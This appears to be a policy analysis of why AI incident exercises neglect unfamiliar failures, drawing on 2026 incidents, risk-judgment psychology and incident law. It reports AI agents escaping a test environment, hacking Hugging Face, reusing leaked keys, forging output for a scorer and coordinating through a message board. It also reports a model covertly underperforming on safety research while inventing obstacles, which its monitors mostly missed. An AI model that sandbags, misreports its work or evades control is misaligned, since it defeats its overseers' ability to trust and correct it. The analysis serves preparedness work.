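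A clearer case of misleading people came in November. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16% when it was capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

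OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts that the model expressed about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model's failure was that it hid its refusal. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company has not found the exact cause.

This episode matters for exercises because it hardly looked like an emergency. Nobody lost data and no system went down. A 10% success rate on hard tasks could simply reflect their difficulty, and only the comparison with 16% revealed the problem. It is also unclear whether the episode meets the agencies' definition of a control incident, which focuses on actions that breach an operator's limits. A company with a good plan for control incidents might therefore not use it in a case like this.

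### Few true cascades

There is much less evidence of cascading failures. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. The outages drew attention to AI, but Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

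The one indirect connection to AI was the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. If so, the AI tools worked as intended and the rushed repairs caused the outage. IT departments have long known that hurried patches can break things, and their existing plans should cover this, although AI may now be finding flaws faster than those plans allow for.

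Parts of the July break-in came closer to an AI cascade. The agents' traffic brought down OpenAI's package service on July 4, and the company paused some tests that used it. Later, agents replaced a trusted piece of software in the shared store with their own version. Other systems could have run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did, so this was at most a near miss. On July 19, agents running a different model found a key that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That failure spread because later agents reused what earlier ones had left, which differs from an outage in one system bringing down the systems that depend on it.

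None of these incidents involved an AI failure in one organization disabling others that rely on it. Organizers have rehearsed such cascades fairly often, although AI systems have caused hardly any on record, and have seldom rehearsed the autonomous and deceptive failures that have happened several times. The agentic incidents came to light only from July 2026 onwards, so earlier exercises could not have drawn on them.

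### Would the 2024 exercise have helped?

CISA's 2024 scenario about a poisoned spam filter calls for roughly four steps: find the attacker, block the malicious site, switch off the filter and report the incident. In July 2026 these steps would have been much more useful to Hugging Face than to OpenAI.

Hugging Face was attacked from outside, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system just days later. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. Nobody seems to have forecast that the attacker would belong to a well-known AI company that didn't know it was attacking. The assumption of an outside adversary did more damage at that company, OpenAI, which on July 17 approached the break-in as a possible victim. The two companies made the connection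 three days later, when they compared the stolen credentials and an account name that had turned up in both investigations. Looking for the attacker would have helped OpenAI only if it had also suspected its own agents.

Blocking also worked for the victim, Hugging Face, which shut the agents out on July 13. Some of them then noted that their keys no longer worked. OpenAI had no single malicious site to block because its agents moved through ordinary services, including the package service, public datasets on Hugging Face and a website that takes screenshots of other websites. Closing one route in early July had only led them to another. After July 19, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and temporarily cut off all outgoing traffic.

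Stopping the test was the nearest equivalent to switching off the spam filter. It would probably have helped more than anything else, provided that OpenAI had kept the test off until it understood the agents' behavior. Some evidence for this comes from early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The attack slowed considerably afterwards.

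But a spam filter is one system, and turning it off lets in some junk mail. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in several experiments. On July 19, it took more than five hours to get from the first alert to stopping the runs. It reported the whole family of research models shut down on July 23, then found another copy running on July 29. AISI needed an hour to stop a single small test. An exercise for a company like OpenAI would have to include the decision its on-call staff faced on June 27, when the evidence was ambiguous and stopping would have interrupted valuable research. The company has since promised to specify who can make that decision.

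Of the skills organizations rehearse, reporting carries over best to agentic failures. Hugging Face's public disclosure put the company in touch with OpenAI within a day, which later allowed the two to match their evidence. Participants in CISA's exercise said they had learned whom to call, which would have been useful here too. Escalation within OpenAI was harder. Responders knew in June about a message board where agents left notes for one another, but the people in charge did not learn why it mattered. OpenAI concluded that such behavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. Responders who know whom to call can therefore still fail to recognize this behavior as a reason to do so.

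Logging also carries over to agent failures. Without OpenAI's transcripts and its copy of the message board, nobody could have reconstructed the attack. But some of those transcripts contained forged output. OpenAI says no attempt at manipulation affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues say they found altered output in the transcripts they read. Both may be right, if the logs accurately recorded a false result. In either case, responders who rely on a log to learn what the computer did would need a second source to check it against, a problem they don't have with spam filters.

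The investigators' own AI tools also blocked some of their work. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved malicious code, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported. It then switched to GLM, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. The METR team ran into similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. Any cyberattack exercise could reveal this problem if the players used their real tools, even if the scenario had no rogue agent.

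*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis by the cybersecurity monitoring group SANS Internet Storm Center, argues that the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy. That is a fair description of what Hugging Face faced, and it explains why preparing for familiar attacks served the company well. It fits OpenAI's position less well, because OpenAI had to work out that it was the source of another organization's emergency.

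None of the four steps would have started in the GPT-6 Astra case, because there was no intruder or malicious site, and nobody would switch off or report a model that only seemed to be struggling. Staff first had to suspect that the poor work was deliberate and then run a controlled comparison to find out, and CISA's scenario gives players no reason to do either.

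## Why do planners judge unfamiliar failures to be improbable?

Exercise planners usually take their threats from a risk assessment, which requires an estimate of how likely each failure is. The estimate for phishing can draw on years of statistics, but the estimate for an AI agent that hides its mistakes is mostly a guess. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the early 1970s, and several of their findings suggest that people will underestimate how likely unfamiliar failures are or, in the economist Thomas Schelling's terms, confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. At least one finding suggests the opposite.

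### Events that come easily to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works because common events are generally easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman explained that it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. The choice of letters is a weakness in the design, though, because by the word count they used, only eight consonants are more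 common in third place, and they picked five of those. Someone who assumed that most consonants are more common in first place would have been wrong about all five letters but right about most other consonants.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they could recall, on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the rest.

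The same thing seems to happen with real dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people estimated how many Americans die from various causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which Combs and Slovic compared these estimates with coverage in two newspapers. Causes of death that the newspapers reported heavily got higher estimates, even after allowing for how common each cause really was (the partial correlations were 0.89 and 0.85). This doesn't prove that newspapers mislead their readers, since editors may print what readers already worry about.

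A planner in 2024 could easily recall hacks, data leaks and deepfake frauds but hardly any serious agentic failures, and so would have rated agentic failures as unlikely. That rating might have been correct, because few organizations were using agents. Availability causes an error only when ease of recall doesn't match real frequency, which seems most likely for deception. Failures like GPT-6 Astra's covert poor work on safety research cause no visible emergency, so they could be common and still leave planners with few examples to remember.

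Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an unprecedented event by trying to think of a story that leads to it, and treat it as nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind. They also suspected that people mostly imagine simple stories in which few things change at once, and credit opponents with less initiative than themselves. Their paper did not test these conjectures. If they are right, few planners would have imagined anything as roundabout as the Hugging Face break-in.

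Experience can also mislead people after a disaster. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Planners who have read about the events of July 2026 may write scenarios in which agents break out of a test environment, and may assume that nothing much worse or different will happen.

### What people miss when a list is short

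A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into smaller causes. Engineers use them to work out how a complex system could fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when large parts of a tree are missing. Their experiment is the most relevant to exercise planning because a list of scenarios, like a fault tree, lists things that could go wrong and is usually incomplete.

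The tree in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two groups each saw a tree with three branches missing. All the students read in their instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

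Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The table shows the average estimates as percentages, based on figures from Slovic and colleagues.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branches (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branches (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
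| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the full tree, the starting, ignition and mischief branches together accounted for 39 points. When those branches were missing, "all other problems" rose by only about 6 points. Students gave the other 33 or so to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which they could still see. The group without the battery, fuel and engine branches moved a slightly larger share of the missing points into "all other problems", but still less than a third.

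The "should have been" figures come from the estimates of students who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the list they see, but not which answers are most accurate. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. If planners react the same way, a short list of AI failures could make AI incidents as a whole seem less of a problem.

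The researchers then gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Those who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% under "all other problems", when it should have been 44.1%. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive as lay people. There were only 29 mechanics in total, so the difference could be partly luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

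People might forget a cause, be unsure which branch it belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested these explanations against each other. It identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates and found that unclear categories could add to the problem.

Suppose an organization's list of AI risks consists of cyberattacks, data leaks, deepfakes, biased outputs and "other". The mechanics' results suggest that even an AI engineer could approve this list without noticing what it leaves out. The engineer may know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, just as the mechanics knew that ignition systems fail. Planners who have never heard of such agent failures would presumably do worse, but the car experiment cannot show this, because everyone has heard of ignition trouble.

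The way a list divides its categories also affects how likely each one seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a fault tree to be more important when it was split into two. Lists of AI security threats often have separate entries for poisoned data, prompt injection and stolen models. If the same list has only one entry for AI systems that misbehave on their own, the layout alone could make attacks seem more likely than misbehavior.

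### Listing the parts of "other"

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of these effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

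P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for the description of A and s(B) is the support for the description of B. Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, which they called unpacking, generally increases its support. Unpacking A therefore makes A seem more likely, and unpacking B makes A seem less likely.

Doctors show the effect in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list. On the longer list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above"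 averaged 69% in total, and gastroenteritis averaged 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

The wording can also change what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Some read that the possible diagnoses included sinusitis, while others read a list of five diagnoses that also included bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a planner's position, because the students had to choose an action.

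This example applies the formula to AI failures, using invented numbers. A planner at an electricity company estimates how many of the next 100 serious AI incidents at companies like hers will fall into each of five categories, including "other AI failure". A colleague then replaces "other AI failure" with a list of four possibilities. The planner has learned nothing new about AI, but the longer description raises the category's support from 10 to 35. Support for the familiar categories stays at 90, so the total is now 125, and each category's probability is its support divided by 125.

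| Category | Before | Support after unpacking | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on an AI system | 35% | 35 | 28% |
| Data leak | 25% | 25 | 20% |
| Deepfake fraud | 20% | 20 | 16% |
| Biased output | 10% | 10 | 8% |
| Other AI failure, in total | 10% | 35 | 28% |
| – agent acts without instructions | | 15 | 12% |
| – AI system misleads its operators | | 7.5 | 6% |
| – failure spreads between organizations | | 7.5 | 6% |
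| – anything else | | 5 | 4% |

If the company can hold only four exercises a year and rehearses the failures it judges most likely, unpacking "other AI failure" changes which ones it rehearses. At first, that category ties with biased output for fourth place, and biased output gets the last exercise because nobody can write a scenario about "other". Once planners list the specific failures in that category, an agent that acts without instructions ranks fourth and replaces biased output.

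The second set of estimates isn't necessarily better. The planner could also unpack "cyberattack" into phishing, poisoned data and stolen models, and most of the change might then disappear. Unpacking can also make estimates too high. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv to each judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The four average estimates added up to 164% when they should have totaled 100%, and all four were higher than the rates in published studies. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail.

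### When a vivid story seems too likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's famous example is Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail fits the description of Linda, so it makes the statement more convincing but less probable.

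Professional forecasters made a similar error. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the event was narrower. The invasion gave the second group a reason why relations might break down.

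This error can make a novel AI failure seem too likely. The event "an AI agent escapes from a laboratory, copies itself to servers abroad and shuts down a power grid so that nobody can switch it off" is a special case of "an AI agent does serious harm that nobody instructed", so it must be less likely. But it makes a much better story, so a planner could easily overrate it while underrating agentic failures in general. The organization might then rehearse the escape without ever rehearsing an agent that places unauthorized orders.

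Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. They mention the scientists who publicly raised the remote risks of early genetic engineering and soon regretted it, when frightening speculation filled the public debate. An exercise about uncontrolled agents could likewise make such failures seem more likely to its players. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is possible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging probability.

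An obvious motive can also make familiar failures seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and had students rank several possible findings by probability. The students ranked "killed one of his employees" slightly higher when the sentence added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive made the killing more believable, even though it excluded killings for any other reason. Scenarios about a criminal gang or a hostile state have an obvious motive. Agentic failures often don't, which may make them harder to believe.

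### From the laboratory to the planning team

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, but expertise only partly protects against these errors. Practicing doctors committed the conjunction fallacy in 91% of the direct comparisons that Tversky and Kahneman gave them about patients' symptoms. Statistical training helped more. When participants rated the two statements about Linda on a scale, 82% of students without it made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Mechanics, doctors and forecasters have many past cases to learn from, which people who assess AI agents mostly lack.

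The fault-tree result is the best replicated. The original team found it again in a second study and with mechanics, and later researchers found it too. Unpacking effects appeared among doctors in both California and Israel, and Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe the same pattern in other research in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. But Tversky took part in all of these studies of unpacking and conjunction, so they are not fully independent. The size of the conjunction effect also depends heavily on the task. The error rate was 56% when students chose which statement about Linda to bet on for a chance to win $10.

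None of these experiments tested people who design AI exercises. The students and doctors judged short written problems in a single sitting, whereas a planning team has months and can consult incident reports, and a colleague may point out what is missing. But if everyone on the team starts from the same risk assessment, they may all overlook the same things.

Planners may also choose a familiar scenario for reasons other than its probability. Someone who estimates every probability correctly could still choose phishing because the organization has a new phishing procedure to test.

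Past exercises only partly match what the psychology predicts. If people tend to imagine stories with few interacting changes, planners would tend to neglect cascading failures. Experts do sometimes miss them. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept their cables apart. But organizers of AI exercises have rehearsed cascades more often than autonomous or deceptive failures. The availability heuristic could explain why they neglected those two, but the shortage of such incidents before July 2026 would explain it equally well, without any bias.

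A version of the car experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give one group of exercise planners a full list of AI failures and another group the same list without the agentic ones. Both groups would estimate the share of failures in each category, including "other", and then choose four scenarios to rehearse. If the second group put little more under "other" than the first, the planners would be making the same error as the mechanics. If both groups also chose the same four scenarios, the error would probably have little to do with what organizations rehearse.

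## Which rules and incentives keep exercises to known scenarios?

An organization can leave a failure out of its exercises even when its own staff have thought of it. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026. In May, two months before the break-in, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents from security agencies in five countries and named "emergent behaviors" among the risks. Several rules and incentives make it harder to turn such a warning into an exercise when the failure is unfamiliar.

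### What the law counts as an incident

Legal definitions probably affect exercises indirectly. A company must report whatever meets the definition, so it needs a reporting procedure, which it can rehearse. The reports also enter official records, which planners elsewhere can use in their risk assessments. An event outside the definition may not be officially recorded at all. The AI incident laws are too new to show whether definitions affect exercises in this way.

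California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
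- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

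The bill's list of incidents covers loss of control and deception, which exercise organizers have seldom included, so it does not favor familiar failures. Most agentic failures fall outside the list because they do too little harm. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that threshold. Nobody died or was injured. The deception category requires no harm, and some agents had forged their output, but they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. It is debatable whether this deception demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

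New York copied California's four categories almost word for word in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Legislature last revised the act in April, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

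The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses the Act's term "serious incident", which covers events that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
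- serious harm to property or the environment

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Counts if it kills or injures someone, or causes a catastrophe | Same | Counts only through the harm it causes |
| Deception of the developer | Counts without harm if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same | No separate category |
| Damage to property or infrastructure, with nobody hurt | Counts only above $1 billion | Same | Counts if serious; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
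| Near miss | Counts only through the deception category | Same | Outside the definition |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face break-in fits it more easily than it fits either American law. It is still uncertain whether the code applies, because the AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking.

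None of the three would cover a purchasing agent that placed a modest unauthorized order. GPT-6 Astra's covert poor work on safety research could count only under the American deception category, and only if it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In October, US agencies defined a much broader category, the "control incident," but their guidance is voluntary. An event can therefore be a control incident under federal guidance without being reportable in California.

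Planners will also learn little from the official summaries. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from 2028, and both will be anonymized and aggregated. Scenario writers need to know what the agents did first and what the staff noticed, but aggregation removes that kind of detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

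### The unit in charge

In many organizations, the people who already run cybersecurity exercises also run the AI exercises. They have the facilitators, contacts and budget, but their assigned job may not include preparing for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions without breaching any computer's security.

CISA's first AI exercise, for example, kept to conventional security threats, although the agency had wanted something broader. Two years later, its bulletin on agents described their autonomy as a source of new cybersecurity risks. The bulletin's recommendations began with fitting those risks into existing cybersecurity frameworks. They also included limits on what agents may do, strong identity checks, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments, but not drills.

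This advice was sensible, and tighter limits on agents would have made the July break-in harder. But it also shows how a security agency can recognize an unfamiliar danger and then handle it like its usual work. The agency focuses on the parts that resemble hacking and gives little attention to a model that does its job badly without obvious signs.

The problem may be worse inside a company, where an agentic failure often has no obvious owner. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the legal, finance, security and AI teams could each reasonably regard it as another team's responsibility. The security team schedules exercises but has no expertise in contracts, and the lawyers may never have run an exercise. OpenAI had a similar difficulty when it struggled to classify its agents' behavior in July.

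### Doctrine and grading

FEMA's exercise doctrine, HSEEP, favors threats and responses an organization has already documented, because planners take the threat from the organization's risk assessment and evaluators judge players by its current plans. Working from these documents is reasonable, since a town that has just rewritten its flood plan should find out whether the plan works.

British pandemic exercises concentrated on influenza partly because the national risk assessment did. The requirement that scenarios be plausible and realistic also gives leaders a reason to reject unfamiliar ideas, as US military planners did before 9/11 with a proposed hijacked-airliner scenario.

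HSEEP doesn't forbid novel scenarios, and a tabletop exercise doesn't need an existing procedure. Because real incidents are an accepted source of priorities, any organization that follows HSEEP can now justify an exercise based on the Hugging Face break-in. The doctrine is therefore more likely to delay exercises about a novel failure than to exclude them permanently. The delay lasts until the failure happens to somebody or someone persuades whoever writes the risk assessment to add it.

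Grading is another obstacle to rehearsing novel failures. HSEEP evaluators use guides that list the critical tasks for each objective, and rate performance on a four-step scale from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". The tasks for a phishing scenario are easy to write, such as blocking the site, resetting the stolen passwords and telling the right people in time.

An organization may have no written guidance on when an engineer should suspect that a model is deliberately doing poor work and hiding it, or on how soon to run a controlled comparison. In an exercise on this failure, evaluators would either have no written task to grade or have to record that the team could not do the job. That finding would be useful, but a manager who has to show good results to a board or funder has a reason to choose a phishing exercise instead. It is hard to know how often managers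 do this, because after-action reports rarely list the scenarios that planners considered and dropped.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans that serve this need for good appearances "fantasy documents". They cover disasters about which an organization has too little knowledge or experience to plan realistically. Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea, evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and recovering from nuclear war. Such plans persuade regulators, the public and often the organization itself that the danger is under control.

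Clarke did not think the planners were usually lying. Organizations have to appear competent, and admitting that nobody could clean up a huge spill might stop the tankers from sailing. Planners therefore likened the unfamiliar disaster to something they knew how to handle. For example, they treated an evacuation from a cloud of radiation as similar to an evacuation before a hurricane, although people fleeing radiation might behave quite differently.

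The organizations Clarke studied wrote detailed plans for novel failures rather than simply ignoring them, but they did not test those plans seriously. An exercise that follows a fantasy document's own assumptions will make the document look sound, while a harder scenario could destroy the reassurance the document was written to provide.

AI companies' safety frameworks could develop the same weakness. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but exercises are not among them. The law prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework, but a company can follow its procedures without knowing whether they would work in an emergency.

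Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 came close to what Clarke described. The national government held a large one every year. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the drills had not allowed for a severe accident or for a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. As the drills grew in scope, they lost substance, and officials came to hold them for appearances. Participants had not learned to use the system for predicting the spread of radiation, which they would need in a real accident.

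The people responsible had considered a combined disaster. In 2010, three years after an earthquake damaged a nuclear plant in Niigata Prefecture, the prefecture wanted to rehearse an earthquake and a nuclear accident together. The national regulator objected that this could alarm residents, so Niigata rehearsed a nuclear accident during heavy snow instead.

Fukushima is strong evidence that a regular, well-funded program of exercises can leave out the most important scenario for years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Japan's nuclear industry was well established and its regulators had publicly maintained that it was safe. Several AI companies have publicly warned that their products could cause a catastrophe, so a frightening drill would contradict their public statements less.

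### When a drill becomes evidence

The Fukushima commission also found that Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, had resisted new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. If a regulator required new protections, opponents could argue that the existing reactors had been unsafe. AI companies may have a similar reason to avoid documenting a dangerous scenario.

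*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to declare the company's practices a public nuisance, order changes and take away the profits. The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint opens by citing the company's own public warnings, its internal policies and signs of trouble it ignored or missed.

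If public warnings can help show that a harm was foreseeable, an after-action report could presumably do so more precisely, because it would record the failure, the date and the participants. The attached improvement plan would list the corrections the company had agreed to make, including unfinished ones. A cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write such a document. This is an inference from the state's argument. The complaint's opening does not mention an exercise, and the lawsuit is not evidence that OpenAI or any other company dropped a scenario for fear of being sued.

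Legal liability can also encourage companies to hold these exercises. A company that rehearsed an agent's escape and then fixed the weaknesses it found could use the record to show that it had taken care. Skipping the exercise would give a company little protection if it already knew of the danger, as California argues OpenAI did. A company that finds a weakness and doesn't fix it is probably in the worst legal position. Companies therefore have good reason to hold the exercise if they can afford the repairs, but a reason to avoid it if they can't or won't make them.

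Security repairs can be expensive. OpenAI said that stronger security for its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

A worried company could also hold the exercise and keep few notes, or ask its lawyers to run it in the hope of keeping the findings confidential. Its own staff would still learn something, but other organizations would not. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, along with assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and whistleblower reports, but the exemption doesn't mention after-action reports.

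The lawsuit includes a dispute over this kind of information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had been transparent and had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Whichever side is right, descriptions of more than 80 incidents would give scenario writers far more material than the handful now public.

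### The rules of October 2026

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended that developers prepare for agentic failures by running drills and simulations of control incidents. These exercises should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies also advise developers to write a policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and to agree on indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. This would make the drills easier to grade, because an evaluator could check whether staff recognized the indicators and followed the policy. However, the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so part of this standard does not exist yet.

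The summer's events clearly shaped the guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had all disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance covers incidents during training and evaluation and is mainly for the companies that do this work. It recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which would have helped Hugging Face. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that use agents, but a bank or a hospital could easily conclude that the guidance is meant for someone else.

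It also builds on existing cybersecurity practice. Many of the recommendations carry a reference code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the one on drills shares its code with ordinary security tests and exercises. This may help security teams adopt the recommendations quickly, but it could also lead them to rehearse only the control incidents that look like hacking.

On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was developing plans for how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The work involves the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Narayan's statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), described these as first steps and promised a specialist capability for major incidents, but did not mention exercises. Still, a plan would give British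 officials something to test, which would remove one obstacle to holding an exercise.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explained that existing arrangements might fall short because an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. If so, a team that rehearses agentic failures at the pace of a normal crisis meeting would practise responding too slowly.

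OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53. It had lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in became public, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards.

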